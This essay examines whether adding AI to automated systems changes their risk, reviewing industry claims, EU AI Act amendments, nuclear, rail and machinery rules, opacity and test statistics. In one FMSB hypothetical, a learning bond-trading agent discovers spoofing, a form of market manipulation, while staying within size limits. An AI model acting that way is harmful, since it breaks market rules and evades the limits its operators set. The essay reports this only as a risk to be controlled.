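# Does adding AI to an automated system change its risks?

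## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), programs built from fixed rules routed share orders, held aircraft at a set altitude, marked suspicious spots on X-rays and listed posts with the newest first. Companies are now adding AI to many of these systems, often by replacing a hand-written part with one trained on data. The unchanged-risk claim is that such an upgrade leaves the risks of the automated function as they were. The claim matters most in regulation, because the rules that already cover the function should be enough if it is true, but regulators who leave those rules alone may miss a change in risk if it is false.

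The fullest statement of the claim comes from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body in which market firms write standards for wholesale trading. *AI in Trading* (2026), an FMSB review that draws on discussions with the body's members, states that risk comes "from the scope and complexity of a task rather than the AI technique". The review also concedes that AI models "may heighten existing risks or introduce new risks" in some uses, so FMSB does not make the claim without qualification.

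Others come closer to doing so. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE, 2024) told the US derivatives regulator that AI is "merely the next step in automation rather than a radical departure". FIA and FIA EPTA (2024), which represent the futures industry and European firms that trade on their own account, said the risk of AI is "entirely dependent on the purpose for which it is used". The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), whose members want no additional financial regulation for AI, said many of the risks "are not new". The Managed Funds Association (MFA, 2026), which represents hedge funds and similar managers, objected to draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. MFA feared the guidance would lead to frameworks that compete with existing ones while covering "substantially the same underlying risks".

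Infrastructure operators make a similar case about the EU AI Act, which puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. GSMA and ETNO (2023), two associations of telecom operators, described AI that mostly optimises network performance as having a "fundamentally low risk nature". Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) want the high-risk class to exclude AI that has operational functions but no direct safety role. Eurelectric (2025), the electricity industry's association, asks for the same exclusion for "supportive or peripheral algorithms". DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, warns in *Powering Europe's future* (2025) that a broad reading of the Act would delay AI in electricity grids.

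Most of these bodies wrote to regulators about rules they hoped to narrow or avoid. They also know the systems well, and several submissions contain admissions that weaken their own case.

### Four versions of the claim

The trade bodies tend to run together four arguments:

1. The function is the same as before.
2. The risk lies in the task, whatever technique performs it.
3. Existing controls will catch any error.
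4. A human stays in charge.

Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs different facts to support it.

MFA's *EC Targeted Consultation on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2024) makes the same-function argument, saying that fund managers use AI to improve standard processes such as research, risk management and fraud detection. The argument is strongest where AI supplies one number to a program that is otherwise unchanged. FMSB describes an algorithm that splits a large order into pieces and trades them over a period, aiming for the market's volume-weighted average price. AI forecasts the prices and volumes, while conventional code still splits, schedules and executes the order. A bad forecast does much the same damage whether it came from a neural network or from a regression, an older statistical method that fits a simple formula to past data.

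For the argument to hold in general, the new part would have to produce the same range of outputs as the old one, fail in roughly the same circumstances, and take on no new tasks. The last condition can easily fail. The uses that FMSB lists as under exploration range from forecasts to software that picks trading venues and bots that carry out sequences of tasks on a person's behalf. In telecoms, Dialogic's *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (2020) found that most AI at the time tuned specific parameters, such as those of a radio signal, but several equipment suppliers already expected AI to end up controlling most network functions.

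The task argument is clearly right that a system's risks depend partly on its task. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) note that an image classifier's mistakes matter far more when it helps to diagnose melanoma than when it identifies Lego bricks. But they count this "application risk" as one of several sources of risk, and list the risks from the data and the learning components separately. To show that adding AI doesn't change a system's risks, the task argument would need the stronger premise that changing the technique while keeping the task the same has no effect on how often or how badly the system fails.

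The trade bodies do not themselves believe that risk depends entirely on purpose. FIA and FIA EPTA list more accurate outcomes and fewer false alarms in surveillance among the benefits of AI. If a technique can lower the error rate while the purpose stays the same, then risk also depends on the technique, and some changes of technique might raise the error rate. WFE also calls drift, where a model's performance declines because conditions no longer match the data it was built on, a risk very specific to AI.

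FMSB's version has a further difficulty. FMSB says that AI makes increasingly complex tasks possible, and that the risk comes from the complexity of the task. Together these claims imply that adding AI will often raise the risk, because it lets the system take on more complex tasks. So even if FMSB is right about where risk comes from, it does not follow that adding AI leaves the risk unchanged.

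Infrastructure operators who call algorithms "peripheral" are making the task argument again, and it depends on errors not spreading to more critical parts of the system. A program that forecasts electricity demand is peripheral only as long as nobody uses its forecast to set a safety margin. Distinguishing peripheral functions from safety functions is reasonable, and regulators do it too. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it has a direct safety function.

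The argument from controls is better, I think most engineers would agree, because it does not require anyone to understand the model.

An independent limit is a control outside the learned component that bounds its output, such as a maximum order size. FMSB points out that trading firms already run such limits between their models and the market, which caps the exposure a model can take on. This settles whether adding AI changes the system's risks only if the harm shows up in the quantity the limit measures.

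FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which existing controls might not suffice. Two dealers in corporate bonds each deploy an agent that learns from its own results how to quote prices. One agent might discover that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them improves its trades, a form of market manipulation known as spoofing. Each order could be within the size limit. FMSB proposes adding a layer of controls that look for prohibited patterns of behaviour. That may well work, but FIA and FIA EPTA expect today's surveillance tools to need further adaptation as AI trading spreads.

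Controls also include the tests that a firm runs before it relies on a model, and these give no protection if the firm cannot run them on the new component. MFA says that existing practice already offers mature methods for validating and monitoring models, but it also says that many smaller managers use off-the-shelf AI tools on which they have "no realistic ability or need" to run the detailed performance tests in the draft guidance. GSMA and ETNO report that telecoms operators cannot properly test an AI system before deployment when the vendor controls the release calendar and pushes the updates.

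A legal version of the argument should be treated separately. In a statement about its letter to the US Congress, MFA notes that investment advisers owe the same duties whether they use traditional software, quantitative models or AI. This is a fact about liability, and two systems that place the same duties on their owner can still fail at very different rates.

The last argument is that a person remains in charge. MFA wrote in 2024, "As with any automation, a human is always involved," and DIGITALEUROPE calls worries about losing human control unfounded, since well-designed AI leaves final authority with human experts. But a person usually supervised the older automated system too. Human oversight keeps the risk unchanged only if that person can spot and stop the new component's errors as reliably as the old one's. The supervisor needs enough information to recognise an error, time to intervene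 and a habit of checking. FMSB warns that traders may come to rely on AI-written summaries without applying their own judgement, as they may with other aids.

It also requires that a human is still in the loop. One example in DIGITALEUROPE's own paper, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes devices in substations that correct minor anomalies autonomously and so reduce the need for manual intervention. This may be an excellent idea, but it means a machine acts where a person used to.

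### What a risk profile contains

In all four arguments, "the risk" reads as if it were one quantity. The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a more useful definition in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They said that describing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers make up a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence, and this list is the system's risk profile.

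Expected harm is the sum of each failure's likelihood multiplied by its consequence. This sum is useful, but it doesn't show whether failures coincide or how sure anyone is of the estimates.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 100 water utilities each run their own rule-based pump controller. Each controller has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and a failure costs €1 million. All 100 then install the same AI controller from one vendor. It is better at the job, and each controller's chance of failing independently falls to 0.4% a year. But a shared flaw now has a 0.1% chance each year of stopping all 100 at once.

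| | Rule-based controllers | Shared AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost of separate failures | €1.0 million | €0.4 million |
| Expected yearly cost of a joint failure | practically zero | €0.1 million |
| Total expected yearly cost | €1.0 million | €0.5 million |
| Cost of a one-in-a-thousand bad year | about €5 million | €100 million |

The upgrade halves the expected harm but makes the one-in-a-thousand year about twenty times as costly. Someone who looks only at averages will call it safer, but a government that has to supply emergency water to 100 towns may disagree. The average is also less certain than it looks, because the table assumes that 100 simultaneous failures cost 100 times as much as one. If neighbouring utilities normally help each other, they couldn't do so when all of them fail at once. If a joint failure therefore cost €1 billion, the expected cost of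 the AI controller would rise to €1.4 million a year, which is higher than before the upgrade.

Ten years without a joint failure would be weak evidence that the chance of one is as low as 0.1% a year. Such a decade is almost certain if the true chance is 0.1% a year, but it would still happen about 6% of the time if the true chance were 25%. The old controllers failed separately and often enough for engineers to know their failure rate fairly well. Even if the best estimates for both systems were equal, the utilities would therefore be much less sure of the new system's risk.

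### Rules, learned components and four features

Such differences might come from how the parts are made. In a rule-based controller, a programmer writes a line that shuts the pump when the pressure passes, say, 8 bar. An engineer can read the line, ask why the number is 8, and test what happens at 7.9 and 8.1. A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers fit to data. They collect past records of pressures, flows and breakdowns, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the outputs match the records well. The finished component may shut the pump at sensible moments even if no line in it contains the figure 8 or anything else that corresponds to a threshold.

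A rule typically fails in a situation that its programmer did not foresee, while a learned component can fail in a situation that its training data did not cover, or because it picked up a pattern that held in that data by coincidence. Tan and colleagues explain why ordinary testing can miss the failures of learned components. Developers usually measure accuracy on data held back from training, which assumes that conditions in use will match conditions in the data. Often they do not match, which is called distribution shift, and a component that scored very well in testing can then perform badly in use.

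The boundary between rules and learning is not always clear. A regression, for example, is also fitted to data, though a person can read its few coefficients. FMSB places techniques on a spectrum and leaves ordinary regressions and simple decision trees out of its analysis. The AI Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". WFE, by contrast, counts algorithmic trading on predefined rules as AI. If AI is defined that broadly, the claim that adding it leaves risks unchanged becomes nearly true by definition, because much of the existing automation already counts as AI. We then learn little from the claim about the effect of replacing a written rule with a neural network.

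Learned components often have four features that could change a system's risks. None is unique to AI, and an AI upgrade may not introduce all four.

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell from inspecting a system why it acts as it does or what it will do next. It mainly affects how sure anyone can be of the estimates. FMSB accepts that firms may be unable to trace an output to particular inputs, but replies that they can still compare a price forecast with the actual price. This is a fair reply for frequent, measurable errors but a weak one for rare errors, because there is little to compare.

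Adaptivity is change in a system's behaviour after deployment, through continuous learning or periodic retraining. It can correct problems caused by drift, but it also means that last year's safety record comes from a somewhat different system.

Correlated behaviour is the tendency of separate systems to act or fail alike at the same time, as in the pump example. Rule-based systems from one supplier can share a bug, but FMSB is concerned that AI systems built with similar techniques or training data may spread the same flaw or crowd into the same trades, even when different firms own them.

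Authority is what a system may do without a person or another system approving or stopping it. It affects how much harm an error can do. A faulty forecast is a nuisance on an analyst's screen, but it causes a loss if software trades on it directly. A designer can also give a rule-based system great authority, so it matters whether adding AI caused the increase in authority or the two changes merely happened together.

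### The baseline and the evidence

The baseline for this claim is the automated system as it worked before AI was added. A human doing the job by hand is the wrong comparison because it mixes the effects of AI with those of the earlier move to automation. FMSB says the move from manual to electronic trading, for example, reduced some risks and introduced others. Comparisons with humans are popular, however. WFE likens bias in AI to discrimination by human decision-makers. FMSB compares the danger of collusion between AI agents with the danger between two human traders, or between two firms with highly automated strategies, and only the comparison with automated strategies bears on the claim.

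The baseline should also include the fixes and improvements engineers would have made to the old system without the AI upgrade, because comparing the upgrade with a version that nobody had maintained for years would overstate its benefit.

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised swap, in which a company randomly assigns users, patients or machines to the old component or the new one, keeps everything else the same, and counts the failures in each group. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups. This method measures common harms well but is much worse at measuring rare ones, since a failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in a trial of 50,000. A trial that gives the new component to one user in a hundred also cannot show what happens once everybody has it, including how many failures would occur at the same time.

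A before-and-after comparison compares a system's record before the upgrade with its record afterwards. Such data are plentiful and take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread because other things change at the same time as the upgrade.

One of those things is how much people use the system. Suppose a device fails 200 times in 10,000 uses before the upgrade and 450 times in 30,000 uses after it. The number of failures has more than doubled, but the failure rate has dropped from 2% to 1.5%. The rate is the better guide to whether the component got worse. But if people use the device more because AI made it cheaper or more capable, the additional failures are a consequence of the upgrade that the rate doesn't show, so an honest account gives both figures.

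Reporting also changes. If staff reported one failure in ten before the upgrade and one in five afterwards, perhaps because the new software keeps better logs or AI makes them nervous, the same number of failures will look like twice as many. Staff can also undercount failures when an opaque component fails in ways that nobody recognises as failures.

The hardest confounder is a new function that ships in the same update as the AI. Suppose a vendor replaces a detection rule with a learned one and also removes the step in which an operator confirms each alarm. If accidents rise, we cannot tell from the record alone which change was responsible. It helps to ask whether the vendor could have removed the confirmation step from the old system. If so, the harm comes from letting the system act without confirmation, not from the learning. If only the AI made the removal practical, the harm counts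 as an effect of adding AI, and the same-function argument no longer applies.

Field adoption studies compare companies or places that adopted AI with others that adopted it later or not at all. They can pick up effects on a whole market that no single company's trial would show. Their weakness is selection, because early adopters may be richer, better run or more desperate than the rest. Researchers reduce the problem by comparing how much each group changed over the same period. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not the effect of whatever led a company to adopt AI when it did.

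Simulation is often the only way to study the worst cases before they happen. Researchers can give a hundred simulated controllers the same flaw, or let learning agents trade with each other for millions of rounds, without hurting anyone. But the results depend on how the researchers built the agents and their environment, so a simulated disaster is good evidence of what can happen but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

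## How regulators decide whether a modification matters

Regulators rarely have a randomised trial to rely on when a company proposes an upgrade, so they need a rule for deciding in advance whether the change needs a new safety review or can go ahead under the existing approval. Several bodies of law contain such rules, and each in effect tests the claim that adding AI leaves a system's risks unchanged. EU legislators ask what an AI component is for and what would happen if it failed. US nuclear regulators ask how a plant's possible failures would differ from those in its existing safety analysis. European railway companies weigh six criteria, and for machinery the EU singles out safety components that learn.

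### The EU's new definition of a safety component

The newest test comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legislators thought the Act's old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class. Recital 7, part of the explanatory preamble, narrows the idea of a safety function to AI that its provider, usually the company that develops it, intends to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience has no safety function.

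Article 6(1a) makes this binding. AI used only for "non-safety related aspects" of optimisation, automation, user assistance and the like does not qualify as a safety component. The telecom and electricity associations had asked for something close to this.

The legislators accepted only part of this argument. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its provider built it to do. Article 6(1b) applies this to optimisation and automation software in particular, but it mentions only health and safety, not property. Lawyers may therefore dispute whether an optimiser counts as a safety component if its failure could wreck a transformer without hurting anyone.

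The amended definition is already law, but the duties that depend on it start later. They apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) follow the same timetable.

These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. Industry had asked for a longer delay. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), more than 110 EU-based businesses supported a two-year pause. The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, most of which are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, mentions one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest under development. In a joint opinion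 of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They also opposed a plan to stop registering certain systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk, and the legislators kept the registration duty in a shorter form.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats some AI systems as safety components because their failure could be dangerous, even if their purpose is not safety. One example is an AI system that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save fuel. It is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that merely learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, since its failure would lead only to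 discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission counts drift, missed detections and late outputs as failures, but the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility.

So the EU has rejected the argument that a system is harmless because it only optimises, but it has not asked whether adding AI changed the risk. A hand-written program that controls the flame badly can also cause carbon monoxide to form, and it falls outside the AI Act because it is not AI. A high-risk label therefore doesn't show that a system became riskier when its maker added AI.

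In recital 37 of the European Union's amending regulation, the legislators justify treating AI differently by citing "specific risks inherent to AI systems", including unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency. This directly contradicts the claim that adding AI leaves a system's risks unchanged, but the legislators give no evidence in the recital that AI has these inherent risks.

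In another respect, the Act favors industry. It classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the law for that type of product already requires an outside assessment or an equivalent procedure. The European Commission notes that the Act "does not determine or change the risk profile of a product". If legislators put a product in a low-risk class because its older controls could do little damage, it stays there after an AI upgrade until someone revises the sector's rules.

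### Traffic lights and grid forecasts

The Commission reads "safety component" more strictly for infrastructure than for products. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) calls the definition for products "expansive", while McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), from another law firm, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway". To count as a safety component of infrastructure, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the operator must be a "critical entity", meaning one that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same program could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another if only the first city's operator has been designated.

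In the European Commission's draft examples, AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk because it directly affects road safety. A platform that analyses live traffic data to improve the flow isn't high-risk, since it doesn't itself trigger any change. The difference is whether the system has the authority to make changes, which seems a sensible first test of whether a modification matters.

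The Commission's treatment of an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on an electricity grid, for example over the next 15 minutes, is harder to defend. A human supervises the system, and its forecasts help the operator plan but also directly influence companies that trade electricity. The Commission admits that a malfunction could mislead both the operator and the traders, leading to a poor choice of which power stations to run, and that this can affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still concludes that the system is not high-risk, because it sees no "direct link between the system and potential harm".

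An indirect harm can still be likely or severe. The number of steps between an error and a blackout matters only if somebody at one of those steps would catch the error. The example relies on a human staying in charge, but doesn't explain why the supervisor or the traders would catch the error.

The example of AI that warns a grid control centre of impending outages has a similar gap. The Commission reasons that even if a warning is wrong, "no outage is created". This is true of false alarms, but it doesn't cover outages that the system misses after staff have come to rely on its warnings and watch less closely themselves. In its chapter on products, the Commission does count such misses as failures.

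The Commission gives better reasons for other exclusions. AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep operating independently. AI that forecasts electricity demand is also not high-risk, because the core safety functions are handled separately. In both cases, the Commission accepts the strongest form of the argument that controls reduce risk, where an independent limit separates the learned component from the harm.

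The draft also fits poorly with Recital 55 of the AI Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are "not necessary" for it to function, much like an emergency stop button. The Commission excludes the traffic-analysis platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, although the recital says the same of safety components. The draft also classifies AI that has replaced a junction's old controller as high-risk, even though the lights need that AI to work.

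The Commission may still fix these problems. It published the draft in May 2026, before the legislators amended the definition. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

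### When nuclear plants went digital

US nuclear regulators faced a similar problem decades ago, when operators began to replace analogue controls with digital ones. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator modify a plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change stays within certain limits. Under the version adopted in 1999, the operator needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment. It also needs approval if the change could allow a type of accident or a malfunction result that differs from any in the plant's safety analysis report. Two other criteria cover methods of analysis and the barriers that contain radioactive material.

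This is probably the closest that any of these laws comes to testing the unchanged-risk claim directly. The operator has a written baseline, and has to compare the modified plant's risk profile with it. (US regulators also clear many medical devices by comparison with older ones.)

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and the safety analysis covers the loss of one pump but not both. The operator replaces these with two digital controllers that are individually more reliable but run the same software. A single bug could now stop both pumps, a common-cause failure whose result the analysis doesn't cover. The operator would need approval even though each new controller has the same function as the old one and is more reliable.

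The NRC took a long time to decide how strictly to apply the rule to software. In 1992 its staff proposed requiring prior approval for almost every digital replacement in safety-related equipment, because software might always introduce a new type of malfunction. In 1995 the NRC settled on case-by-case evaluation instead. Guidance from 2018 lets operators argue that a software failure is sufficiently unlikely, using evidence about the design, the quality of the development process and the product's record in use. The NRC did not intend this route for replacing entire systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency.

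The NRC came to accept that new technology can leave the risks essentially unchanged, but it expects the operator to show this for each upgrade. This is easiest for a digital device so simple that engineers can test every relevant combination of inputs. A supplier of learned components would struggle to provide some of the evidence, because nobody can test a component that reads camera images that thoroughly.

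### Six questions for a railway

European rail law relies less on a written baseline. Under Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company that proposes a change affecting safety must use expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. Where no national rule settles the matter, it considers six criteria:

- Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
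- Novelty: how new the change is to the railway sector and to the company making it.
- Complexity: how complicated the change is.
- Monitoring: whether the company would be unable to watch the change throughout the system's life and step in.
- Reversibility: whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system.
- Additionality: how significant the change is when added to recent safety-related changes that the company judged insignificant.

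A significant change triggers a formal risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The regulation does not weight the criteria for significance, so two competent companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same upgrade.

Some of these criteria concern uncertainty, since a novel component's failure rate is harder to estimate. Monitoring and reversibility affect how long a mistake can cause damage. Additionality covers the combined effect of successive changes, which a review of one change at a time would miss. A company can turn a rule-based system into a very different one through a dozen updates, none of them significant alone.

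Rail law also allows the same-function argument, but showing that an AI performs the same function is not enough. In the formal assessment, a company may show that a risk is acceptable by comparing its system with an existing "reference system". The reference system must have an acceptable safety record and still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must also be similar to those of the company's system.

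### Machinery that learns

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires closer scrutiny of some safety components because they use machine learning. An outside body must assess those that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. For example, the manufacturer of a conventional device that detects people near a machine can do its own assessment if it follows the official standards, but it can't if the device learns, even when the task is the same. In the preamble, the legislators give reasons for the stricter treatment such as opacity, autonomy and dependence on data.

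The category may be narrower than this reasoning suggests. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that keeps changing in use. A model that its maker trains once and then freezes does not keep changing, but it can be just as opaque and just as exposed to distribution shift. If regulators read the phrase literally, much of the AI that companies add to machines could fall outside the category.

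In 2026 the European Union left this category in place but exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, because the Act overlapped with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add matching health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers got their sectoral rules, but the legislators evidently thought that the existing rules, written for machinery in general, needed additions before they could cover AI.

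### One junction under every test

At a hypothetical junction, sensors in the road detect waiting cars, and a rule-based controller extends the green light while more cars arrive, up to a fixed maximum. Separate hardware forces the lights into a safe state if conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. The city replaces the rules with a learned component that uses camera feeds to decide which direction gets a green light and for how long, but keeps the separate hardware. The vendor retrains the model every few months and sends the same version to 200 junctions.

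The risk of conflicting green lights is no higher than before, because the hardware that prevents them hasn't changed. But the model might fail to detect cyclists in heavy rain and leave them at a red light until some lose patience and ride through it. A bad update might also jam traffic at all 200 junctions on the same morning and hold up ambulances.

Only the AI Act governs this upgrade. Under the European Commission's draft, the system would be high-risk if the city's road operator is a designated critical entity, even if the vendor described its purpose as better traffic flow. If the operator is not designated, the system falls outside the infrastructure category, even though the cameras, model and cyclists are the same. A system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply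 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

An engineer who borrowed the nuclear rule would start by listing the ways the old controller could fail. A broken sensor could already leave a cyclist waiting indefinitely, so that result is not new, and the engineer would have to find out whether it had become more likely. The citywide jam is new if the old controllers could fail only one at a time. But the engineer would find this only by reviewing the 200 junctions as one system, because each junction would pass if reviewed separately.

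Under the rail criteria, the city would probably call the change significant. The technique is new to its staff, a failure could kill people, and staff in a control room may not be able to tell that the model has stopped detecting cyclists. Keeping the old controllers in their cabinets would make the change easier to reverse, which would weigh against calling it significant. Under the additionality criterion, the city would have to assess a year of retraining as a whole, even if each new version had seemed harmless.

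The answer is least certain under the borrowed machinery test. The model learns, but only when the vendor retrains it at intervals, so it doesn't evolve by itself at the roadside. The vendor could also argue that the separate hardware performs the safety function and the model only manages traffic.

| Test | Opacity | Adaptivity | Correlated behaviour | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act classification | Not a criterion | Drift counts as a failure in products | Not a criterion | Often decides the outcome |
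| Nuclear rule | Only through weaker evidence on likelihood | Each modification needs a check | Covered within one plant | Covered if it makes failures worse or different |
| Rail criteria | Partly, through novelty, complexity and monitoring | Covered by monitoring and additionality | Depends on where the company draws the system's boundary | Partly, through failure consequence |
| Machinery category | A reason for the category, but not a criterion | Decides the outcome | Not a criterion | Matters only for safety functions |

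Whichever test the city used, someone would have to work out how the new component could fail. An engineer with no readable rules to start from might never think to test the component with cyclists in heavy rain.

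## Opacity: when nobody can read the rule

The old controller at that junction might contain a rule that keeps the light green for one more second if the sensor detects another car and the light has been green for less than 60 seconds. An engineer who reads this rule will notice that it doesn't mention bicycles, and can check, before any cyclist gets stuck, whether the sensor detects them. The learned component that replaces the rule turns camera images into timings through millions of multiplications, and nobody could tell from reading them that bicycles are missing.

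The rule also lets the engineer prove that this part of the program can't extend a green light past 60 seconds, whatever the sensors report. The city could keep that guarantee after the upgrade by adding a hand-written cap after the learned component. But it couldn't prove that every waiting cyclist gets a green light within two minutes, because nobody can define "a waiting cyclist" as a condition on millions of pixel values. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which advises Britain's nuclear regulator, makes the general point that companies tend to use learned components for tasks too complex to specify completely, and without a complete specification nobody can verify the behaviour in every situation.

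Researchers can sometimes prove that a small neural network satisfies a safety property. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues did this for a drone collision-avoidance system. An earlier version of the system looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which engineers had replaced with 45 neural networks to save memory. Each network had 300 neurons and took only five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft. Katz's team proved several safety properties for every input in a given range, and found an input that violated another. Such proofs are harder for networks that process camera images, because an image contains far more than five numbers and the properties that matter are much harder to write down.

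Being able to read the rule also matters after an accident. If the old controller strands a cyclist, an engineer can find the responsible line, change it, and work out what else the change affects. If the learned component strands a cyclist, the engineer can replay the images and get the same bad timing, but the cause lies in a huge number of weights, the internal numbers set by training, and no single weight is wrong. The usual fix is to add pictures of cyclists in the rain to the training data and train again. This may also change how the component behaves in dry weather, so the vendor has to repeat most of the testing, as the ONR report points out.

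### Secrecy, lack of expertise and the method itself

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reaches its output. The owner may keep the algorithm secret, people may lack the expertise to read it, or the method may produce something that no human could follow even with full access and the right training. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera add that speed can worsen the problem, because if a vendor retrains a model every few weeks, a full review may take longer than the model stays in use.

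Secrecy and lack of expertise also make hand-written programs opaque, so they belong in the baseline. Adding AI can increase both, for example when a company replaces its own code with a vendor's model. But only the machine-learning method itself makes a component opaque to its own developers.

The Horizon scandal in the UK shows how opaque ordinary code can be. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system with no learned components, in its branches. Bugs made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

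One bug came to light at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. When a subpostmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen appeared to freeze, and each further key press recorded the delivery again. The accounts then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. Fujitsu found that the same fault had occurred more than 100 times over five years.

Subpostmasters could not inspect the code or see Fujitsu's records of known errors, and most would have lacked the expertise to use them. English courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A group of subpostmasters eventually sued and obtained some of the records, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

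So it is unfair to compare an AI upgrade with an ideal program that everyone can read. Still, once experts had the error records, they could trace particular shortfalls to particular faults. A court that ordered a company to hand over a neural network would get a file of millions or billions of numbers. It would help that the experts could run the network, but they couldn't read it.

### What a clean test record proves

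Companies can test a system even when they can't read its rule. A written rule shows where its behaviour changes, so testers can learn a lot from a few tests around that point. But a learned classifier's output can change abruptly at inputs that nobody has identified. The ONR report calls these "cliff-edges" and warns that a defect can lie between two test cases that both pass.

The alternative is to run many realistic trials and count the failures. Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

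(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The rule requires very long tests when failures are rare. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one device would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 devices would take about 34 years.

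Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If some deaths occurred, as expected, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Human drivers are the wrong baseline for an upgrade to existing automation, but the arithmetic works for any target rate.

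Testing can be used on any kind of software, but Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that it could not demonstrate the reliability required of life-critical programs. They were writing about conventional code, for which engineers combine tests with readable designs, code reviews and sometimes proofs. When a learned component replaces the code, engineers have to rely mostly on tests. Yet some makers have sold AI medical devices without clinical testing and later recalled them.

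The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Ten thousand frames from a video of one cyclist aren't ten thousand independent trials. Distribution shift does more damage. Say a share *s* of the situations in use is of a kind that never came up in testing. The clean record puts no limit on how often the component fails in those, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate becomes:

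(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*

After 30,000 dry-weather trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate in dry weather. If 5% of real situations involve heavy rain, the overall bound is just over 5%, and a million more dry trials would hardly change it. The component probably won't fail every time it rains, but the test record can't rule this out. Tan and colleagues note that outdoor systems face a wider range of conditions than indoor ones, so *s* will tend to be larger for traffic lights than for a warehouse robot. The old rule may also fail in the rain if water gets into the sensor, but an engineer can see from the code that no other step depends on the weather.

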